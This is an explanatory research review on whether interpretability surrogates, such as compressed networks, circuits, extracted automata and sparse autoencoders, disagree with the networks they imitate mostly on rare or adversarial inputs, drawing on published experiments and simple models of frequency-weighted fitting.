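Khalid and colleagues made one direct comparison between pruned and unpruned networks. They produced heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction and measured how much the maps overlapped. The overlap fell as they removed more weights, but it was not consistently lower for rare classes. This is weak evidence against clustering, partly because overlap between heat maps does not measure whether the networks' predictions agree. The researchers also used 500 test images per dataset, with classes at their natural frequencies, so a chest X-ray sample would contain only one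 or two cases of the rarest disease.

### Typical images are the easiest to copy

Even when every class is equally common, some images are more typical of their class than others. Jagielski and colleagues trained 90 copies of a network that classifies small pictures of clothing, using the network's own outputs as training labels. They ranked the test images by how typical each was of its class, then counted how many copies gave each image the same label as the original network did. Agreement rose with typicality under every measure of typicality they tried. By the two best measures, nearly all 90 copies agreed with the original on roughly the most typical half of the images.

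These copies were not simplified, and they differed from the original only because of randomness in training. Disagreements can therefore cluster on atypical images even when a copy has as much capacity as its original.

One of the two best measures of typicality is the distance to the nearest adversarial input, meaning how much someone would have to alter an image to change its label. An image with a short distance is close to a boundary between two labels, where a slightly different copy of the network is likely to disagree with the original. For that measure, the result is mainly about how difficult images are to classify, so "typical" does not simply mean "common" here.

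### Rare facts in language models

Language models make it easier to separate rarity from difficulty, because researchers can count how often a fact's answer appears in a large body of text. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including two kinds of pruning and one of quantization. They checked which facts the damaged models still got right, counting only questions that the intact model had answered correctly. Every wrong answer they counted is therefore a disagreement with the intact model, although the count misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

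Facts with rare answers tended to disappear first. For questions about capital cities, the rank correlation between a fact's survival and how often the country and capital appeared together had a median of 0.42 across the eight models. For science questions, the correlation with the answer's frequency was 0.38. As a control, the models looked up codes supplied in the prompt, which required no memory of facts. The correlation there was 0.08.

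Wang and Bagci also measured each question's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one. Frequency still predicted which facts survived compression when they held the margin constant. This is the clearest evidence that rarity matters apart from difficulty. But the margin barely predicted which facts compression would remove, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.13, so it may be a poor measure of a single question's difficulty. Holding it constant could leave other kinds of difficulty uncontrolled.

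Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested three models under 11 compression methods and grouped questions by the popularity of their subject. Mild compression preserved well-known and obscure facts at similar rates. Harsher compression often removed a larger share of the original accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones.

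The two studies define rarity differently. A question about an obscure person can have a very common answer, such as "politician". When Wang and Bagci held the country's frequency constant, the capital's frequency still predicted survival, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70, but the country's frequency had little effect once they held the capital's constant. The models also answered fewer obscure questions correctly to begin with. If many of those correct answers were common words that a damaged model still tends to produce, the share that survived would be high. Grouping test questions by the wrong kind of rarity can therefore hide the clustering or reverse it.

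The effect also varies between models. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports how well heavily quantized small models could define 429 rare words and 100 common ones. LFM2.5-1.2B lost 49% of its accuracy on the rare words but only 7.6% on the common ones, a drop that could be chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 36.7% even on common words, while Gemma-2-9B lost nothing on either kind. Quantization hurts rare words more only when it does enough damage to reduce accuracy noticeably but not so much that common words suffer too.

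Many pruning methods run the network on a small sample of text to decide which weights to keep, and a random sample contains few rare words. *Frequency Matters* (2026) describes an experiment that instead used a sample with a more varied vocabulary. This improved fidelity on rare words but reduced it on common ones. The number of rare words in the sample did not predict the benefit by itself, so the variety of the whole sample may matter more.

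### Circuits in their worst cases

Circuits are closer than compressed networks to the surrogates that people build for understanding. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three circuits that earlier researchers had found in small language models:

- **Name prediction:** the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the answer is "Tiffany".
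- **Docstring:** the model names the next parameter in the description of a Python function.
- **Greater-than:** the model completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

To run a circuit, they let its connections process the test input and filled the other connections with values the model had computed on a second input. For each task, they took 1,000 test inputs and 1,000 second inputs and paired each test input with every second input, giving a million mixed pairs. In a separate test, they used matched pairs, as the circuits' discoverers had done. In the name task, for example, the two sentences in a matched pair mention the same object and place. For every pair, they calculated the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's.

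| Task and pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Standard deviations from mean to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name prediction, mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.6 |
| Docstring, mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| Greater-than, mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.1 |
| Name prediction, matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| Docstring, matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| Greater-than, matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.5 |

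The results for mixed pairs are weak evidence of clustering, because the circuits do badly on average. If the full model were almost certain of the right name, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that name a probability of about 0.6%. The worst name-prediction case is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, but even the largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution would be about 4.9 above. The mixed pairs are also not independent, because each test input appears in 1,000 of them. One sentence, in which Justin gives a kiss, accounts for four of the ten worst cases.

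Matched pairs give better evidence. The name circuit's mean divergence on them is low, but its maximum is about 15 times the mean, compared with less than three times for mixed pairs. In the worst of these cases, the circuit confidently repeats the giver's name instead of naming the recipient. Still, a divergence can't fall below zero, so we should expect a long upper tail when the mean is small. In a million draws from an exponential distribution, a simple model for such quantities, the maximum would be about 13.4 standard deviations above the mean, and only the name circuit's maximum exceeds that.

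A large divergence doesn't always change the top answer. With mixed pairs, the greater-than circuit gave the same top answer as the full model even in its ten worst cases. In most of these, one sentence had a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid completions, and the other allowed almost any year. With matched pairs, the divergences were far smaller, yet the top answer differed in six of the ten worst cases. After "1520 to 15", the model's top answer was "30" and the circuit's was "21". Both are valid, but the circuit seems to lack the model's bias toward round numbers.

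Six of the name circuit's ten worst mixed cases mention a kiss or a necklace, and the other four mention a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. When they grouped all the pairs by object, kisses and necklaces had especially high divergences in the upper percentiles, though some other combinations of object and place also did badly.

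None of these objects is rare in the test, because the sentences use only eight objects with equal probability. A kiss, for example, appears in about one sentence in eight. The experiment can show that a circuit fails more on some ordinary inputs than on others, but it includes no rare inputs on which to look for failures. The researchers think the circuit could do very poorly on objects other than these eight, which they did not test.

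## What happens on inputs chosen to cause errors?

A network and its surrogate usually disagree more often on adversarial inputs than on ordinary ones. Some of the difference comes from how attackers choose the inputs, so even an excellent surrogate would disagree with the network more often on them.

### Copies of a clothing classifier

Jagielski and colleagues measured this with their unsimplified copies of a clothing classifier, the ones that agreed with the original most often on typical images. Two copies can differ because of their random starting weights or the random order in which they see the training images. Jagielski and colleagues matched both of these to the original, only one of them, or neither, and repeated each run ten times. They then measured agreement on three kinds of input:

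- **Test images:** ordinary pictures of clothing.
- **Adversarial images:** the same pictures, altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the original network's error, then moves every pixel in that direction by the same amount, here 25 on a scale of 255.
- **Random images:** every pixel has a random brightness, so the picture looks like television static.

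| Random choices matched to the original | Test images | Adversarial images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and image order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Image order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

When neither choice matched, the copies disagreed with the original on 6.6% of test images, 32.9% of adversarial images and 39.8% of static images. The rate was about five times as high on adversarial images as on test images, and six times as high on static, even though the copies had as much capacity as the original. Matching both choices made almost no difference on test images but raised agreement on adversarial images by more than six percentage points.

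The paper's text describes these figures as agreement among the ten copies, but the table's caption describes them as fidelity to the original. The gap between ordinary and adversarial images is large either way.

The result for static is hard to interpret because static images look similar, and a network may give nearly all of them the same label. Two copies could then agree on almost every static image or on almost none, so an average of 60% could combine pairs that almost always agree with pairs that almost never do.

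Jagielski and colleagues don't report how often the adversarial attack, FGSM, fooled the original network. FGSM often fails because it takes only one step, so the 67% agreement figure covers both images that fooled the original and images that didn't. We should expect agreement to be very different in the two groups.

### Why a successful attack favours disagreement

When there are only two labels, the rate at which a network and its surrogate agree on successful attacks equals the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks on one model that also fool the other. Suppose a network only has to decide whether a sign is a stop sign, and an attacker alters 1,000 stop signs until the network gets every one wrong. If the surrogate gets 300 of them wrong too, the two models agree on those 300, because there is only one wrong answer, and disagree on the other 700.

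Now suppose that there are 40 kinds of sign. The surrogate may still be wrong on 300 of the altered signs, but it could answer "yield" where the network answers "speed limit". If it gives the network's wrong label on half of the 300, the models agree on only 150, or 15%. In general:

Agreement on successful attacks = t × m,

where t is the transfer rate and m is the share of transferred attacks on which both models give the same wrong label. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of such attacks, counts any misclassification by the second model as a success. A transfer rate defined this way is only an upper limit on agreement when there are more than two labels.

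A surrogate that always gave the correct answer would disagree with the network on every successful attack. A high disagreement rate on these inputs may therefore reflect the network's weakness as much as any fault in the surrogate. The disagreement still matters, because someone who studied the surrogate to learn how the network behaves under attack would be wrong about every input on which the two disagree.

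The formula also gives a rough estimate of how often the copies in the clothing experiment repeated the original's errors. This assumes that the copies agree with the original on 93% of the images where the attack fails, as they do on ordinary images. If the attack left the original with a wrong answer on 90% of the images, the overall agreement of 67% implies that a copy repeated about 64% of those errors. If the attack succeeded on only half of the images, the figure is about 41%. The copies therefore probably shared many of the original's errors, but far from all of them.

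Which model looks worse also depends on which one the adversarial inputs were built to fool. In research on transfer, "surrogate" means the model on which an attacker builds these inputs before trying them on the real target. If the inputs don't transfer, the surrogate is wrong and the network is right. Inputs built to fool the network make the network look worse instead, even for the same pair of models.

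### How often attacks transfer

If attacks always transferred and always produced the same wrong label, the selection effect would disappear. Early research found that attacks transfer surprisingly often, even between different kinds of model. Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this to attack networks they could only query. They trained a copy on the network's outputs, built adversarial inputs on the copy and sent those inputs to the network. Jagielski and colleagues note that transfer is higher when the models are more similar. A faithful surrogate should therefore share more of its network's errors than an unrelated model would.

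Newer studies still find transfer, but the rate depends heavily on the pair of models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a test of 32 pairs (four source models and eight targets) on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Some of the models had gone through adversarial training, which uses adversarial inputs to teach a model to resist them. Attacks built on these models reduced the targets' accuracy more than attacks built on ordinary models.

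By contrast, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent link between a model's robustness and how well attacks built on it transfer. It ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and tested nine attacks, with correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. The results are compatible because this study compared defended models with one another, whereas *Defense That Attacks* compared them with undefended ones.

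Many researchers build all their attacks on a single undefended network, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that this can overestimate how well attacks transfer. A transfer rate measured on one pair of models is therefore weak evidence about another pair, especially when the other pair includes a decision tree or a short program instead of a second image network.

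### Detecting attacks by disagreement

If many attacks don't transfer, a defender can treat disagreement between two networks as a warning. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* proposed an early detector of this kind. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Classification Difference of a Robust Surrogate Model* (2023) builds on the finding that image networks are modestly robust to attacks made on other networks.

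Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) report the most detailed results in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*. They trained simple models on the predictions of image-classifying networks, including a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images, and a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the examples of each. They attacked the networks with seven methods in 23 variants. Their simplest detector flags an image when the surrogate's label differs from the network's, so its detection rate is a disagreement rate.

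| Images and network | Ordinary images | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, SimpleNet | 2.45% | 6.69% | 91.35% |
| Handwritten digits, DualPath | 3.34% | 1.94% | 98.47% |
| Clothing, DualPath | 6.53% | 6.23% | 88.93% |
| Small colour photographs, DenseNet | 4.10% | 60.94% | 75.52% |

The disagreement rate was 14 to 37 times as high on successful attacks as on ordinary images. The second row is the easiest to interpret because it compares the network with a single nearest-neighbour surrogate. For the other rows, Feldsar and colleagues combined two surrogates and flagged an image only if both disagreed with the network, except for the colour photographs, where one was enough. They also chose the combinations that worked best on a sample of the same attacks, so a surrogate chosen for another purpose would probably show lower rates.

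Failed attacks are a useful control because the images have been altered but the network still classifies them correctly. For digits and clothing, disagreement on these images stayed between 2% and 7%, close to the rate on ordinary images. Altering the image made little difference unless the network got it wrong, as the selection effect predicts. The control is imperfect because weak attacks fail more often, so more of these images come from them.

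Selection doesn't fully explain the disagreement. On the colour photographs, disagreement reached about 61% even when the attack failed, so the surrogates must often have been wrong where the network was right. These surrogates took their inputs from the network's internal activations, and an attack may disturb those activations without changing the network's final answer.

On the same photographs, some strong attacks also fooled the surrogates. At medium strength, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of one, produced disagreement on only about 20% of successful attacks. This is probably because the attack pushed the activations so far toward the wrong class that the surrogates computed the same wrong answer from them.

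Feldsar and colleagues compared surrogates that used activations with ones that used the raw image, on digits and clothing. The activation-based surrogates matched the network best on ordinary images, but most of them were worse at detecting attacks. Since they raised fewer false alarms, their lower scores must come from attacks they missed. A surrogate that shares more of the network's computation seems to share more of its errors, so it imitates the network better under attack but is worse at detecting the attack.

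### An attacker who knows about the surrogate

An attacker can also look for inputs on which the network is wrong and the surrogate makes the same mistake. Feldsar and colleagues simulated an attacker who had full access to the network and knew which kinds of surrogate the defender used, but had neither the trained surrogates nor their training data. The attacker trained replacement surrogates on similar images, then searched for changes to input images that would fool the network while keeping the replacements' outputs close to the network's.

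Two other detectors were also tested. One measures the distance between the two models' output probabilities, and the other flags an image when the surrogate is not confident.

| Detector | Digits, standard attacks | Digits, informed attacker | Photographs, standard attacks | Photographs, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different labels | 91.35% | 74.26% | 75.52% | 69.30% |
| Distance between outputs | 91.99% | 16.83% | 87.93% | 51.48% |
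| Low surrogate confidence | 89.12% | 89.11% | 82.32% | 72.27% |

About a quarter of the informed attacks on digits evaded the label comparison, compared with about 9% of the standard ones. These rates are only roughly comparable, because the informed attacks used a different search method and were tested on only about 100 images per dataset. The distance detector did much worse because its threshold was loose. The search could stop once the two sets of probabilities were close enough, even if their top labels still differed. Comparing labels would have caught about 80% of the digit images built to evade the distance detector.

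Evading the label comparison took about 425 queries per digit image instead of 51. The simulated attacker could not run the actual surrogates, but a real one might be able to. That attacker would check each image first and send only those on which the models agreed, so the label comparison would catch none of them. When an attacker can test both a network and its surrogate, their agreement is therefore no evidence that an answer is right.

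### Searching for disagreement directly

These attacks are all designed to cause errors, and disagreement is a by-product. Weiss and colleagues instead searched for disagreement so they could correct the surrogate. They extracted finite automata from recurrent networks that accept or reject strings, using L\*, an algorithm that learns from two kinds of query.

In a membership query, L\* checks whether the network accepts a particular string by running the network on it. Once L\* has enough answers, it builds the smallest automaton that fits them. It then makes an equivalence query to check whether the automaton and the network agree on every string. If they don't, L\* needs a counterexample, a string on which they differ, to build a better automaton.

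No one can answer an equivalence query by trying every string. Weiss and colleagues instead built a second, rougher automaton by sorting the network's internal states into groups and treating each group as a single state. They explored the two automata side by side, looking for a string the two classified differently. When they found one, they ran it through the network. If the L\* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its groups and compared again.

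One of their examples uses strings of the letters a to z and round brackets, which the network should accept only if the brackets balance. Suppose the rough automaton groups the network's state after "(" with its state after "((". This implies that adding ")" has the same effect in both cases. But the L\* automaton accepts "()" and rejects "(()", and the network gives the same answers, so the group has to be split in two. These splits, called refinements, gradually make the rough automaton more accurate.

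Each counterexample extended the L\* automaton by one level of nesting. An early version handled only unnested brackets. The search then returned "(())", which the network accepted and the automaton rejected. The next version handled two levels. The string "((()))" led to a third level, and so on up to the eighth.

Weiss and colleagues compared this with a random search that tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, starting with the shortest. They gave both methods 400 seconds on two networks of different designs, the GRU and the LSTM:

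| Network and search | Deepest nesting the automaton handled | Agreement with the network on its training strings |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, refinement | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU, random | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM, refinement | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM, random | 3 | 94.19% |

Random search does poorly here because deeply nested strings are rare. The only six-symbol string with three levels is "((()))", and a random six-symbol string has about a 1 in 482 million chance of matching it. Longer strings are more likely to have three levels, because letters can fall between the brackets. Random search took 231 seconds to find a 24-symbol string with three levels for the LSTM, while the refinement method found a three-level string in about three seconds.

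The comparison also shows that a fidelity score on random strings would mean little in this case. Almost none of them contain balanced, nested brackets, so an automaton that rejected all nesting would agree with the network on nearly all random strings. The training strings were a much harder test because Weiss and colleagues deliberately generated balanced ones.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement, because the researchers check it on the network. But the search can stop too early. In one of 54 experiments on simpler, randomly generated languages, the method accepted an automaton with only two states. The average for the three networks in that group suggests that this automaton agreed with its network on only about 79% of ten-symbol strings. A small random sample would have exposed the problem, so it makes sense to use random sampling as well as the counterexample search.

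### When the network is wrong

Some of the counterexamples revealed errors by the network rather than the automaton. The second-to-last one for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although it had classified all roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. The random search found no such string.

A clearer case involves strings that must contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. The network was right on all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton that followed the intended rule exactly. The automaton therefore agreed with the network on every test string, giving it a fidelity of 100% on the test set.

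The search continued for another 85 seconds and found "aca11", which the network accepted even though it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The network also accepted "blw11" but rejected "dnm11", with no obvious reason for the difference. The first automaton therefore described the rule perfectly but misdescribed the network. To match the network's behaviour, later automata had to follow the rule less accurately and become much larger, reaching 118 states when time ran out.

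Weiss and colleagues report that cases like this were common. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses also had perfect test accuracy, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The search found that string in 1.6 seconds, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The search generated 13 counterexamples for a network trained on simple lists, and eight of them were errors by the network.

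However, finding a network's errors doesn't guarantee a good surrogate. For the email network, the method produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to reproduce. The extraction was still useful as a test of the network.

### Recovering the weights

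Jagielski and colleagues also made copies by calculating a small network's weights from its outputs on carefully chosen queries, instead of training on examples of its behaviour. These copies showed no weakness on adversarial inputs.

The method works on networks with one hidden layer of units called ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's output therefore changes at a constant rate until one of the units switches on or off, when the slope suddenly changes. The attack proceeds in four steps:

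1. **Find the kinks.** Query the network along a random line and work out where its slope changes. Each kink is a point at which one unit switches.
2. **Compare the slopes.** At a kink, measure how much the slope changes in the direction of each input. If it changes by 6 for one pixel and by 2 for another, the unit's weight on the first pixel is three times as large as its weight on the second, ignoring signs.
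3. **Find the signs.** Changing two pixels together shows whether their weights have the same sign, and further queries show on which side of the kink the unit is active.
4. **Solve for the last layer.** Once the hidden layer is known, the output is a weighted sum of known quantities, so ordinary least squares gives the remaining weights.

Copies of networks that classify handwritten digits matched the originals on all 10,000 test images for networks of up to 50,000 parameters. At 100,000 parameters, small errors in the recovered weights made the copy and the original differ on two images. About one slope measurement in 10,000 was wrong, and the mistake carried over into a constant added to the unit's sum. Because that constant can affect any input, there is no particular reason to expect errors of this kind to cluster on rare inputs.

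Jagielski and colleagues then used a little training to correct the errors while keeping most of the recovered weights fixed. The copy then agreed with the original on 100% of the test set at 100,000 parameters and 99.31% at 400,000. They ran 20 steps of PGD on each copy and tested the resulting images on the original network. The transfer rate was 100% at every size, even the largest, where the two networks still disagreed on some ordinary test images.

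This 100% isn't directly comparable to the 67% for the trained clothing copies, because the images were different, the attack was stronger, and it targeted the copy instead of the original. The 100% is also a transfer rate, and with ten digits the two models could have given different wrong labels. An attack that pushes an image well past a boundary would succeed despite small differences in the weights, so a direct search for disagreement might still find some near the boundaries of the largest copies.

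The result shows that a copy can stay close to its network on inputs chosen to cause errors if it reproduces the network's computation. But a recovered copy is as large and as hard to read as the original, so it doesn't help someone who already has the weights and wants to understand them. An outsider also needs the network's raw output scores at high precision, and hiding or blurring those scores prevents the recovery. Even with precise scores, some networks would require an impractical number of queries.

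As published, the method does not extend to networks with more than one hidden layer. The kinks in these networks come from several layers, and it is hard to tell which layer a particular kink belongs to. The attacker also can't directly set the inputs of a deeper unit, because they are the outputs of other units. Small numerical errors in the first layer cause larger ones in the second, and the errors keep growing with depth.

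## Why does fitting to an average sacrifice rare cases?

A copy as large as the network can match it almost everywhere, but a surrogate that people can read usually has to be much smaller, so it has to leave out some of the network's behavior. If its maker selects it for high average fidelity, it will tend to leave out behavior that affects few inputs, because those omissions lower the average least. Disagreements would therefore cluster on rare inputs even if rare inputs were no harder to match than common ones.

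### An objective weighted by frequency

Divide the inputs into groups that don't overlap. Let pᵢ be the share of the reference distribution D that falls in group i, and let dᵢ be the rate at which the network and the surrogate disagree within that group. Then:

Disagreement(D) = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

Eliminating all disagreement in group i lowers the average by pᵢdᵢ, where pᵢ is the group's share of inputs and dᵢ is its disagreement rate. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network on every input in two groups, one with 10% of inputs and the other with 0.01%. Fixing the first group improves the average a thousand times as much as fixing the second. The average also ignores how much harm an error would do, so a group where mistakes are disastrous gets the same weight as an equally large group where they are harmless.

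Suppose that a network follows a very long list of rules, each governing its own inputs, and that the i-th most common rule governs a share of 0.608/i². The first rule then governs 60.8% of inputs, the second 15.2% and the tenth 0.6%, and all the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that the surrogate has room for a fixed number of rules, which it reproduces exactly. Its average fidelity is highest if it contains the most common ones:

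| Rules in the surrogate | Share of inputs they govern | Inputs governed by the next rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.2% | 1 in 199 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1 in 16,800 |
| 200 | 99.7% | 1 in 66,500 |
| 1,000 | 99.94% | 1 in 1.6 million |

A surrogate with 100 rules agrees with the network on about 99.4% of inputs but may fail on every input governed by the other rules. Doubling it to 200 rules raises overall agreement by only 0.3 percentage points and doesn't improve agreement on inputs governed by rule 201 onward. If the surrogate always fails on those inputs, their concentration ratio doubles from about 165 to 330, because overall disagreement halves while theirs stays at 100%.

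The surrogate has to output something on inputs it has no rule for, and it will sometimes match the network by chance. With only two labels, it might match half the time, which would raise the fidelity of the 100-rule surrogate to 99.7%. The remaining disagreements would still all fall on the rarer rules.

### Unequal costs and shared structure

The example assumes that every rule takes up the same space. If some rules are more complicated than others, the best surrogate contains those that govern the most inputs per unit of space. A rule that governs 1% of inputs but needs 50 lines of code covers only 0.02% per line, less than a one-line rule that governs 0.1%. The surrogate can therefore keep a simple rule for a rare case while dropping a complicated rule for a more common one.

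The other assumption, that the rules have nothing in common, matters more. Suppose that half of the inputs governed by rule 100 onward actually follow one general rule, which takes up no more space than any other. A surrogate with the 99 most common rules and this general one agrees with the network on about 99.7% of inputs, as much as one with 200 separate rules. The general rule covers even the rarest of its cases without taking up extra space.

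Only some kinds of surrogate can express a single rule that covers both common and rare cases. The automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted from bracket-matching networks had to grow with each level of nesting, but a short program that keeps a list of open brackets handles any depth. Facts such as national capitals have no such rule, because knowing one country's capital doesn't help with another's. This may be why some of the clearest evidence for a rarity effect in compressed language models came from questions about capitals.

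When rare inputs share structure with common ones, the surrogate is most likely to disagree with the network on the rare inputs that break the shared pattern. For example, the rule "add an s" gives the right plural for thousands of rarely used English nouns, but it fails on "ox". A test limited to rare, regular nouns would show no clustering of disagreement.

The example also depends on how quickly the shares fall. Suppose instead that there are 100,000 rules and the i-th rule's share is proportional to 1/i, which falls much more slowly. The 100 most common rules then govern only 43% of inputs, and the first 200 govern 49%, so a surrogate that learned only those rules would have a clearly low average agreement with the network. Average agreement can be high despite many failed rules only if a few rules govern nearly all inputs.

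### Weak directions in projections

Projections make a similar trade inside a network, with variance taking the place of frequency, because they keep the directions along which its internal vectors vary most. Suppose that a feature adds a vector of length a on a share p of inputs and nothing on the rest. The variance it contributes is:

Variance = a² × p × (1 − p)

A feature of length 1 that is active on half of the inputs contributes 0.25 to the variance, while one active on 1% contributes about 0.01. The rare feature would need to be about five times as long to contribute as much. If the features occur independently and are at right angles to one another, a projection with room for k directions keeps the k features with the most variance. It can therefore lose a feature that is rare, weak, or both.

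Rare features may also tend to be weak. Friedman and colleagues cite evidence that how strongly a network represents a feature can depend on how common the feature was in training and how hard it is to compute. If the feature active on 1% of inputs is also half as long as the common one, it contributes about a hundredth as much variance.

Variance measures how much a feature changes the activations, which can differ greatly from how much the network's answer depends on that feature. The bracket network relied on fine differences in depth that barely changed the activations but were not necessarily rare, so the information lost in a projection does not always concern rare cases.

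### Missing features in sparse autoencoders

An SAE has room for a limited number of features, and its training minimises an average over a large body of text, which gives more weight to concepts that appear more often. Common concepts should therefore get features of their own, while those rarer than some cut-off go without. As the SAE grows, the cut-off should move toward rarer concepts.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found both effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and looked for features specific to individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, checking 100–200 concepts in each category. Concepts that were common in the training text almost always had a feature, while rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below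 one divided by the number of features in use. The largest SAE used about 12 million features, so this frequency was slightly below one appearance per 12 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion working features to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them.

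A missing feature may not cause a wrong output, because other features could together identify the concept. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. Anthropic's researchers trained the SAEs on text much like the model's own training data, so a rare concept could be missing because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training data or because the model represents it weakly.

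*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for SAE features in image models that match labelled properties of birds. None of the four photographs retrieved for "purple underparts" showed a bird with them. The paper attributes this to too few such birds in the training photographs. The shortage is of examples rather than space in the SAE, so a larger SAE trained on the same photographs might not fix it.

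Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes it possible to separate the effects of rarity and weakness. He studies an idealised SAE that minimises the average of the squared reconstruction error plus 2λ times the total strength of the active features, where λ sets the penalty for using features. Suppose that the SAE lacks a concept that adds a vector of length r to the activations on a share p of inputs. If a new feature represents this vector with strength z, the cost on each of those inputs changes from r² to (r − z)² + 2λz. The best choice is z = r − λ, which gives:

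Improvement = p × (r − λ)², if r is greater than λ.

If r is less than λ, the feature isn't worth using on any input, however common the concept is. Above that level, frequency determines which features get the available space. With λ = 1, a concept of length 3 that appears on 1% of inputs is worth 0.04, while a stronger concept of length 5 that appears on 0.1% of inputs is worth only 0.016. An SAE with room for only one does better with the weaker, more common concept.

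By the same formula, if space were unlimited, adding a feature for a concept that appears in a single training example would still bring a small improvement, provided r exceeds λ. Dorrell derives that if a locally optimal SAE reconstructs every training activation with an error of length at most λ, adding features cannot improve it. The space limit therefore causes the loss of rare concepts, while the penalty causes the loss of weak ones. In practice, a very large SAE may still fail to learn a concept from one example.

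An optimal SAE can leave out only certain features. Dorrell shows that if it has a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" feature has to absorb some of the labrador direction, because labradors appear only when dogs do. A rare breed would presumably shift the "dog" feature very little, so the SAE would reconstruct that breed's activations much like those of a typical dog. The surrogate would then get the details wrong even though it got the general category right.

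Dorrell also derived conditions that the features of an optimal SAE must satisfy and checked them on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small's activations on web text. He found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features on the training text, and none on English Wikipedia. Some pairs violated the conditions on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loanwords was active over much of French Wikipedia, including everywhere that a grammatical feature was active.

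This supports the idea that an SAE's features suit the mixture of text used to train it. But the test covered only the 3,700 features that were active often enough to analyse, so it provides little evidence about the rarest ones. The conditions also concern how features relate to one another, and violating them doesn't necessarily change the model's output.

### Giving rare cases more weight

If frequency weighting is the cause, changing the weights should change which cases the surrogate loses. In the example with 100 rules, rule 1,000 governs a hundredth as many inputs as rule 100, so counting each of its inputs slightly more than 100 times would make it the better rule to keep. Replacing rule 100 with rule 1,000 would lower average fidelity by only about 0.006 percentage points. Protecting a rare case can therefore reduce average fidelity very little, if somebody knows which case to protect.

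Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried two ways of changing the weights for SAEs, the first of which changes the training data. They started with an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on general web text processed by the language model Gemma-2B. They searched the same web text for passages similar to a small sample of physics papers and collected 13.9 million tokens. They then trained the SAE further on these passages and compared it with one trained further on all of the web text.

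Gemma-2B had lower perplexity on physics papers when it ran on activations rebuilt by the physics-trained SAE than on those rebuilt by the other SAE, with the same number of active features. More of the rare words in those papers were also among the top ten words promoted by at least one of the physics-trained SAE's features. The two SAEs had the same number of features, so the improvement came from using them differently.

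Training repeatedly on the small physics sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions written as instructions. Giving more weight to one part of a subject can therefore reduce quality on another. Neither perplexity nor the word test measures fidelity directly.

Their second method changes the objective. It replaces the average loss with a "tilted" loss:

Tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of exp(t × Lᵢ)),

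where Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on example i and t controls the tilt. When t is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average. When t is very large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose that 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. Under the ordinary average, each example gets 1% of the weight in training. With t = 1, the badly rebuilt example gets about 36%, and with t = 10 it gets nearly all of it.

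Muhamed and colleagues report that SAEs trained this way were better at detecting concepts, with similar perplexity. The gain meant losing narrow features that allow precise control over a single concept. Nobody has to list the rare cases in advance, because the method gives weight to whatever the SAE reconstructs badly. It could therefore also give a lot of weight to garbled text, and it can't help with a concept that never appears in the data.

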